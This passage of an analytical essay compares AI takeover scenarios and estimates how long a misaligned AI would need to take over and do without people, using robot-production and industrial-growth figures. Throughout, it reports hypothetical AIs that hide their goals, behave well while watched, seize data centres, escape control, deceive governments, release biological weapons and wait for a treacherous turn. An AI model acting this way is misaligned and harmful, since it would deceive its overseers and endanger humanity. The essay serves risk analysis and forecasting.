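Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland why such a capable system would need more than two years to finish the takeover. Lifland answered that he and his co-authors didn't feel strongly about the exact number and hadn't thought that much about the timing. Their general view was that people had already lost by the end of 2027, and that the system had little to lose by waiting until it was extremely confident that its industry could run without people. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, gives the same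 reason in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, where he says a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them.

The thirty months are thus an estimate of how long it takes to build an economy. We can infer little from them about how long it would take to defeat people, or whether the AI would kill them at all. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and said many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thought keeping people alive would slow the system's expansion only slightly.

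### How the authors have revised their dates

*AI 2027* presented 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though its authors' median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication. The authors have since postponed their forecasts by several years and then reversed most of that change.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, made the first large revision in December 2025 with a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's assumptions, the central date for a "superhuman coder", a system that outperforms a company's best programmers, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before reaching that stage. Three more changes added about a year each: new estimates of other parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for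 computing power to run experiments.

Some newspapers took this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several such articles contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo still expected basically the same sequence of events as in the scenario, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

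In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised the figure to about 75% in July, after more data came in. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

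A much larger change followed in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

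All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that level, a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. The scenario had put this in August 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

### Whether the stages have become longer

Besides moving the dates, the authors lengthened their estimate of the stage from full coding automation to superintelligence. In the scenario, this stage takes nine months, from March to December 2027. By February 2026, Kokotajlo reported a median of about one year for it and Lifland about two. On AXRP, Lifland put his 80th percentile at about ten years, meaning he saw roughly a one-in-five chance that the transition would take even longer.

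AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to how quickly successive improvements arrive. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's central case, each takes 1.2 times as long if the only thing improving is the AI's judgement about which experiments to run. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would take about three months at the old ratio and 26 months at the new one.

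old ratio: 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … ≈ 3.2 months

new ratio: 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + … ≈ 26 months

The difference between the models is smaller than this, because computing power also grows in the new one and better coding helps. The ratio is also very uncertain. In 38% of the new model's simulations, each doubling is still faster than the one before.

These revisions hardly change the scenario's total length. If the nine months became twenty-four and every part stretched evenly, the three months between Agent-4's arrival and the point of no return would become eight. The whole sequence would take 38 months instead of 33, assuming the thirty months of building stayed the same. The change would matter much more to people trying to prevent a takeover, because they would have eight months instead of three to act on the first warning signs.

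Lifland said on AXRP that the authors tried for a while to write a good ending in which safety work took more than two or three extra months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause required very hopeful assumptions about international politics. In the published slowdown ending, the safety work happens to succeed within the few months available.

### Buterin's objection

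Thirty months of rapid progress could also help defenders. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's defences about the same. He points out that the scenario's own graphics include cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. A civilisation that could do that should also be much better at stopping a pandemic.

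He roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that immediately alert people to an infection by a factor of 3, and somewhat stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5.

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He estimates that a ten- to twentyfold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. He accepts that people today would be slow to install the equipment. But if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

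Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from attacking, because an AI that already has a powerful position would risk losing it. He doesn't expect defenders to win outright, and he thinks a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

One reply is that the same AI would run the defences. In the race ending of AI 2027, China's AI, the second-strongest, is also misaligned. It reaches an agreement with Agent-5 in 2028, and Consensus-1 replaces both of them in 2029. By then AI systems work throughout both armed forces and have captured governments and the media. New sensors would send their data to the AI they were meant to guard against, and it could suppress that data.

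Buterin anticipates much of this. He writes that large-scale defence needs three conditions:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security.
- Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. He is more optimistic about hacking than most specialists. He argues that if software developers have highly capable AI too, they can find nearly all the serious flaws in critical software before releasing it. He suggests countering persuasion by giving people their own AI, running on their own devices, to check what a more powerful system tells them. Equipping politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough at first, since the scenario's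 decisive events fit within one election cycle.

None of the three conditions holds in the race ending, so Buterin's disagreement with AI 2027 is mainly about what happens before December 2027. If independent defences exist by then, people may not have passed the point of no return, and the years of factory building would give them time to strengthen those defences. If none exist, the extra years help only the AI. Simple equipment is a partial exception, because an air filter installed in 2027 would keep working without any AI to run it.

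Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline. His argument is stronger the later powerful AI arrives, so the most recent forecasts, which predict an earlier arrival, weaken it. A slower transition to superintelligence would strengthen it, since defenders would have eight months rather than three to install equipment and give officials independent advice. Even then, they would have to start before they had clear proof of the danger.

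### Ten months in Clymer's story

In Clymer's story the attack comes about five months after the first hostile step, which leaves no years of build-up for defenders to use. The system, U3, belongs to a company called OpenEye. It develops hidden goals in late 2025 and behaves well while the company makes it more capable. Then events move quickly:

- In March 2026, U3 secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres. It also begins weapons research through front companies and feeds false intelligence to the United States and China.
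- About four months later, the research succeeds. In July, U3 tricks the two countries into a war.
- Two weeks into the war, U3 attacks the world's population with biological weapons.
- By January 2027, only 3% of people are alive.
- By 2029, U3 is building nuclear power plants.
- By 2031, robots outnumber human workers, and U3 no longer needs people.

The story's dates contain a mistake. The war starts in July 2026 and the attack comes two weeks later, but the story dates the attack to June. The attack should fall around August, because the research starts in March and takes four months, and the attack comes four weeks after it ends. Late July would also fit if the research began on March 1.

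The weapons research and the preparations for war happen at the same time and take about four months each. The wait before the attack adds one month, and the collapse of society adds about five.

total = max(4, 4) + 1 + 5 = 10 months

The research can't keep pace with U3's thinking, because many experiments take days. Clymer calls these delays U3's "biggest bottleneck". To reduce them, U3 replaces some tests with simulations and runs thousands of others in parallel, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

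Four months is enough time for about thirty consecutive four-day experiments, which isn't absurdly few, but Clymer notes that in 2024 researchers thought the kind of weapon in the story was at least ten years away. Doing ten years of work in four months means working thirty times as fast as human researchers. At the tenfold speed-up that Amodei gives as a minimum for biology, the research would take a year and the whole takeover about eighteen months, so other people and AI systems would have eight more months to discover it.

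It is also unclear when people lose control in this story. The narrator says humanity has already lost in early 2026, before the war has properly begun. U3 estimates that OpenEye would need nearly six months to remove U3 from its machines. If OpenEye had found out in March and started immediately, it would have finished in about September, roughly a month after the attack. But U3 also expects that it would struggle to spread further once discovered, and it starts the war because it doesn't want to rely on winning a direct fight. A government that learned of the plan in April could have raided the laboratories without first cleaning every computer. On that reading, the point of no return is closer to August than to March.

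The "two years" in the title cover the whole story, from February 2025, when it opens with an ordinary new AI product, to January 2027. The hostile part takes up only the last ten of those 23 months.

Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast. He describes himself as a 22-year-old who hasn't seriously studied biology since high school, and he expects his guesses about the final stages to be "probably wildly off". March 2026 has passed without any known event of this kind, so only the order of the stages and the intervals between them remain useful.

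### The Sable story

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs its new system, Sable, on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours before releasing it. During that night, Sable begins to plan against its makers. After the release, it gets copies of itself running outside the company's control and secretly gathers money, computing power and human helpers.

Sable still needs people at this stage, so the pandemic it causes leaves many of them alive. The survivors depend on AI for treatment and to fill the gaps in the workforce, and they hand over more and more computing power and machinery. Sable uses these to become far more intelligent. It then develops technology that lets it do without people, and humanity dies out as Sable's industry expands.

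Yudkowsky and Soares present this story as one possible route and are much more confident about the ending than about the steps that lead to it. The story gives the exact length of the first night but doesn't date the later stages, so it can't support an estimate of how long the whole takeover would last. It does show that an AI could decide to act against people long before it could do without them, since the decision takes one night but the machinery it needs has to come from an economy that people still run.

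### The three scenarios compared

The table measures both dated scenarios from the first hostile step. For Clymer's story, it uses August 2026 as the date of the attack.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Agent-4 and Agent-5 gain influence, September to December 2027; factories follow, 2028 to 2030 | Weapons research and false intelligence, March to July 2026 | One sixteen-hour night, then a secret stage without dates |
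| Point of no return | End of December 2027 | March 2026 according to the narrator, arguably as late as August | No date |
| Last step | Killing of nearly everyone in mid-2030 | Attack in about August 2026; 3% alive by January 2027 | Humanity dies out after Sable can do without people |
| Recovery or expansion afterwards | Industry throughout the solar system by 2035 | Industry recovers; robots outnumber human workers by 2031 | Industry goes on expanding |
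| First hostile step to last step | About 33 months | About 10 months | Not given |
| First hostile step to doing without people | At most 33 months | About 5 years | Not given |

In Clymer's scenario, U3 takes much less time than Consensus-1 to kill most people, but longer to become able to do without them. U3 destroys most of the economy before it has one of its own, so it has to rebuild with human workers, whom it depends on until 2031. Consensus-1 uses the existing economy to build its own before it attacks.

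The rebuilding is also a weak point in the faster plan. One reader objected under Clymer's post that 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industries running, so the AI would soon stop working. That 3% is roughly 240 million people, a large workforce, but in the story they are scattered and starving, and they may not include people who know how to run a power station or a chip factory. U3 tries to reduce this risk by stocking hidden bases on every major continent before the attack. If those supplies ran out too soon, the plan would fail after killing most of humanity.

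Lifland said on AXRP that he thought a misaligned system would usually do better by staying inside its company than by escaping. An escaped system would have far less computing power than its rivals, and people might discover it and unite against it. A system that stayed could end up directing the company and then the government. He thought escaping made the most sense for a system that couldn't make its successor share its goals, since it would lose its chance anyway by staying. U3 combines the two strategies, keeping control of OpenEye's data centres while smaller groups of copies work outside.

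The two stories also differ on rival AIs. In *AI 2027* the only serious rival is misaligned and makes a deal. In Clymer's story there are several rivals, some of them loyal to people, and one openly accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials ignore the warning because it comes from competitors who would gain if OpenEye slowed down. This is also a problem for Buterin's proposal, since independent AI advisers help only if people believe them. But the rivals do force U3 to hurry, which is why it attacks before it can support itself. Consensus-1 has no rival left, so it can finish its factories before it attacks.

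## Building an industry that runs without people

The slow stage in both dated scenarios is building an industry that AI systems can run on their own. Its length depends on how fast robots, factories and power plants can multiply. It is one of the few parts of a takeover that can be estimated using real production figures.

### Why extinction requires an industry and control may not

An AI system that killed everyone before it could run the industry it depends on would also destroy itself. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, all of which depend on human workers. If everyone died tomorrow, most of the power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI systems would stop. Chips last for years, but replacing them takes mines, refineries, chip factories and the factories that make their equipment.

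In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, used the term "self-sufficient AI" for a set of AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The systems would have to grow as well as survive. At first they might grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and put up new buildings and power plants.

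The definition also depends on what people have handed over to AI. An AI that could run power stations doesn't count as self-sufficient if people still run them, because the robots it would need might not exist. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, arrived at a similar condition. It examined whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could do so through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, lists four requirements. The AI would need extinction as its goal, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help while hiding its purpose,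 and the ability to keep operating without people.

The last requirement matters because killing everyone takes longer than killing most people. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to find the survivors after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

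The study also implies that people would have some time to respond, depending on how soon they noticed, though Vermeer gives no figure in months or years. Some communities would cut themselves off once a pandemic looked likely to end the species. Making the planet too hot for people would take industrial-scale chemical production, which the AI would have to hide from international monitoring throughout.

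All of this concerns extinction, but *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their streets, and an AI would need some equivalent. A comment defending the reply adds that an AI with lasting control could take billions of years to cause extinction, if it wanted extinction at all.

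Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Such a takeover needs no robot industry, so it wouldn't have to wait for the thirty months of building in *AI 2027*. But people would still have some power, because the AI systems would lose their electricity if enough power station workers refused to work. AI control would therefore be permanent only if people couldn't organise such a refusal or didn't want to.

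### Milestones before and after self-sufficiency

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation that can apply to any part of the economy. She defines each stage by what would happen if all the people in that sector stopped working.

| Stage | What happens to output without people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | It falls drastically, but not to zero |
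| Parity | It falls less than it would without the AI systems |
| Supremacy | It rises |

No major sector has clearly reached even the first stage. Tractors and harvesters make farms far more productive, but without people to operate them, nothing would be harvested. Chess has reached the last stage, because a human partner now only slows a chess program down.

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, their suppliers and power plants. She thinks research is close to adequacy and might reach it within a couple of years, then reach parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. Production would reach these stages later. By then, she expects AI systems to learn new skills from far less data than now, so progress would mainly depend on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

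Adequacy in AI production is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient, and supremacy comes well after it. Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by the time of supremacy, and says AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to. Supremacy is therefore better understood as a date by which a takeover would be easy, and people may not be safe before then.

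### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Later that year she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Their estimates differ by decades. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

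Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches at a university. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee knows of no missing invention that would explain the delay, and he suspects the causes are repairs, the remaining human labour and thin profits. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

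Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are probably useless because of their "brains", not their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and factories already produce thousands of these robots a year. Lee partly agrees, and wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They therefore disagree mostly about hardware and the people who maintain it.

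Cotra also thinks superintelligent systems might develop tiny machines that copy themselves, instead of relying on large robots. Lee thinks this might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop, and the limits on experiments would apply to it too.

### Hands and repairs

Lee argues that no robot hand comes close to a human one. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires the right amount of force, which human hands judge with the help of many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she recalled it, Brooks argues that there is no good training data for an AI because people don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that a robot might manage with different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for their cameras'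 weaknesses.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder sides with Cotra. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Crude hands can therefore do skilled work if they are controlled well. But Binder concedes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so these examples don't show that the work would be fast or cheap.

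Speed and cost may matter less to a hostile system than to a business. Lee asks when robots will be worth buying, but a system planning to do without people needs only robots good enough to keep its industry running. Lee says that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if the machines they operate had bigger knobs.

Reliability is harder to do without. Lee's example is a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. The number of working robots an industry can sustain is the number it builds each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If nobody could repair the robots, an industry that built 10 million a year would have the following numbers in service:

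robots that last a week: 10 million × 1/52 ≈ 190,000

robots that last five years: 10 million × 5 = 50 million

Human bodies work for decades and heal small injuries on their own. Lee thinks robots of steel and plastic may never match this, much as aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways but can't land on a branch. Repairing robots also takes work, which a fleet could do itself only if its robots were good enough with their hands.

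### What chip workers know

Lee also asks readers to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Lee expects similar problems throughout the economy.

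Cotra answers that chip companies would profit from automating this work, so developers would already have trained AI systems to do it by the time it mattered. She adds that future systems may be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. If a factory's routine work is already automatic, replacing the remaining staff would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't expanding as fast as she expects demand to grow, and a shortage of trained people makes it harder to build factories elsewhere. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but wonders whether hard-to-transfer expertise would still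 be the bottleneck. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

The system can learn these things more easily and safely while people are alive, because it can watch them work, ask questions, and make mistakes that cost only money. If it discovers a gap in its knowledge after everyone has died, it has to fill that gap by experiment before its existing chips wear out. A cautious system would therefore have good reason to run every part of the chain itself, perhaps for years, before relying on it.

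### How many people the machines would still need

Cotra and Lee agree that an intermediate stage would come first. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them what to do, so they would need no expertise. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way ten years or more before robots could do everything, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the work, with perhaps only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee first guesses tens of millions of people, and later says he doesn't know whether it's millions or hundreds of millions. He is confident that thousands would be too few, because somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Robots might do 99% of each job, but the remaining 1% is spread all over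 the world, so a mine in Chile would still need a person on site.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks a takeover becomes much easier once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then coerce a small group, or find enough people willing to help it, and would no longer need the rest of humanity. If the number stayed in the tens of millions, the AI would have to keep a whole country's worth of workers fed, housed and obedient.

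Lee's argument about the last 1% also suggests that profit alone might not lead to self-sufficiency. A company usually profits most from bolting a simple, durable robot to the factory floor and hiring a person to bring it parts. Lee therefore watches humanoid robots. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill the gaps eventually, because an AI trained on a broad enough range of physical tasks could also do jobs that nobody had thought worth automating.

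Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs each year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* estimates a related figure, the share of each dollar spent on a product that pays for machines and other capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. A share close to 100% would mean almost no paid human work went into the product. But one low-paid worker whom no machine can replace would hardly change the share, so it can't substitute for a head count.

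### Epoch's estimate of robot production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026) estimates how quickly factories could turn out robots if robots suddenly became very useful. Denain and Rivière, who work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, look at how production has responded to sudden demand in the past and work out which factories and parts would be in short supply.

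They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. If that continued, annual production would reach about 75 million in 2031. They don't trust the trend, because it starts from a very small base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

Past emergencies give some idea of how fast an industry can grow. Even with plenty of government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. Its production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before it mobilised for the war and by 180% a year afterwards. Each year's output went from 1.25 times the previous year's to 2.8 times, so this multiple rose about 2.2-fold. In the most comparable cases, it rose between 1.4- and 2.2-fold. Denain and Rivière suppose that a similar surge in demand for robots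 begins at the end of 2027, when they assume that factories make about 200,000 humanoids a year and that production doubles every nine months. If the surge sped up this growth as much as in the past cases, humanoid production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The second method gives a lower figure. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West, though American companies have converted existing car plants in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of these workers could train during construction.

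The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of one important kind each year, and each humanoid in the estimate uses six.

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about thirty times 2025 production, even if no other industry got any of these gearboxes. Denain and Rivière think that output could rise ten- to thirtyfold after a surge in demand, because gearboxes are much easier to make than chips. If most manufacturers copied the hands of Tesla's Optimus robot, which each have about 50 separately motorized moving parts, the number of gearboxes per robot might triple. Simple grippers with good software might make such hands unnecessary for many jobs.

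| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if gearbox makers expand quickly and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple designs |

The zones in *AI 2027* produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. That is above the range Epoch considers plausible for two years later. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Epoch assumes that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, while a superintelligence runs it in *AI 2027*. The scenario's million also isn't limited to humanoids. The world already makes nearly 3 million wheeled robots a month, most of them vacuum cleaners. A mixture of arms, vehicles and other simple machines would need fewer of the scarcest gearboxes than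 the same number of humanoids.

But better management would not remove the wait for the first factories. The zones open in the first half of 2028. If new factories take six to nine months to build, only the first group could be open by December, so almost all of the scenario's capacity would have to be in that group, and suppliers would have to expand just as fast. A million robots a month by the end of 2029 or 2030 would be easier to believe.

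### How fast robots could double their number

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that robots build more robots. Making a billion robots at 10 million a year would take a century, so reaching that number within a decade or so depends on robots making the factories, machines and materials for more robots. Growth then becomes exponential, and the doubling time matters most.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides this growth into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras, and reorganises firms. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive, better management might triple output, and the number of manual workers might double as people lose office jobs to AI. In the second stage,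 robots replace the human workers and together can build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology. Forethought thinks that very small machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

For the second stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate a first doubling time of roughly a year. The first method compares the value of a factory's physical capital with the value of what it produces in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much as their capital was worth.

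5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Labour costs would lengthen the doubling time, but factories without people could run day and night, which Forethought thinks would shorten it by more. Forethought also assumes that very capable AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock is worth three such workers, or six if it is as good as the best of them. Forethought puts the robot's price at $100,000.

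40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The five-month estimate is too optimistic because the price is based on a factory that already exists and will be used for many years. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one year. Forethought trusts this method less than the first. It calls the whole work a rough research note and at one point puts the first doubling time at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

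### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

Binder reached a similar figure with much more detailed data in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then calculated the fastest the whole system could grow if all of its output went into making more of itself, using today's production methods but no human workers.

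The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds one cost after another, assuming that all plants run day and night, as they might in a war. The doubling time in years is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
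| Delays in construction and installation | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how quickly the economy could double. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but even if robots cost nothing, doubling the economy would take ten months. Most of that time goes into producing the factories, machines and materials that the robots work with. Better production methods would help more. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that redesigned methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

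Industry would grow more slowly with people in charge, because they would want houses, food and holidays as well as new factories. A misaligned system that had already taken control could put nearly everything into growth, so the same industry might double in 14 months instead of 26.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy does not have that mix. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, and the fastest-growing economy would need that share to be about 17%. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

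Input-output tables also capture little tacit knowledge, since they record purchases and equipment. In the comments on the first part, one reader argued that advanced chips might be the real bottleneck because their production is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but admitted that the problem might be hidden inside a larger category. Another reader suggested making older, simpler chips, which are easier to mass-produce.

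Some economists expect growth to be much slower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" restrain it. When every task in a chain is necessary, the tasks that improve slowly limit output, however good machines become at the others. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. By then, he thinks, machines could probably do the last task too.

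Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year people might remain necessary for more than four years of extremely fast growth. An AI system that wanted everyone dead would have to wait until they were no longer needed. Binder's calculation is mostly about how fast industry could grow, not when it could run without people, and it assumes that AI can already do all the necessary work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

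### From a million robots to a billion

Suppose an AI starts with a million capable robots and needs a billion, the upper end of Lee's range. That takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. But costs usually fall as an industry grows. In the American economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern, their doubling time would halve after every three doublings.

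(3 × 1) + (3 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.25) + (1 × 0.125) ≈ 5.4 years

Forethought considers anything from one to five doublings plausible before the growth rate itself doubles. The table shows how long all ten doublings would take under different assumptions.

| First doubling takes | No speed-up | Twice as fast after every 5 doublings | After every 3 | After every 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.8 years | 2.7 years | 1 year |
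| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10.8 years | 4 years |

When growth accelerates like this, the early doublings take most of the time. In the 5.4-year case, the AI has 100 million robots after about 4.7 years and a billion eight or nine months later. The total time therefore depends much more on how soon the first million useful robots exist and how long the first few doublings take than on whether the AI needs 100 million robots or a billion.

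If Epoch's surge in demand came at the end of 2027, factories could probably have made the first million humanoids by about 2030. Adding 5.4 years gives about 2035 or 2036, close to the end of the ten-year period in Cotra's forecast. But this requires robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027, good enough hands, and no long delay over chips. If capable robots arrived ten years later, all these dates would be ten years later too.

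*AI 2027* allows much less time. Factories make a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and with production doubling every year, they would build about 30 million more by the middle of 2030, when the killing happens. That might be enough if Lee's guess of tens of millions of workers is right and a robot can do at least one person's work, but it would be far too few if the industry needed hundreds of millions of workers.

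As with laboratory research, companies would have ordinary reasons to do much of this building before any hostile step. The exception is work that would be unprofitable to automate, such as the last human job at a remote mine. A misaligned system would have to arrange that automation without a good business reason. Cotra suggests watching for attempts by AI systems to make themselves less dependent on people, and unprofitable automation would be one of the clearer signs.

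## How long a misaligned system would have to wait

An AI system that plans a takeover may spend more time waiting than acting. During the wait it does its ordinary work well, so people can't tell when the wait began. How long it waits depends on how fast its chance of success improves and how likely it is to lose its opportunity in the meantime.

### The treacherous turn

The usual name for the end of such a wait is the "treacherous turn". In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. In his story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians because their software makes errors of judgement. As the software improves, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much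 more general system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and let it out. The accident record was accurate, but it covered only systems too weak to gain anything by betrayal.

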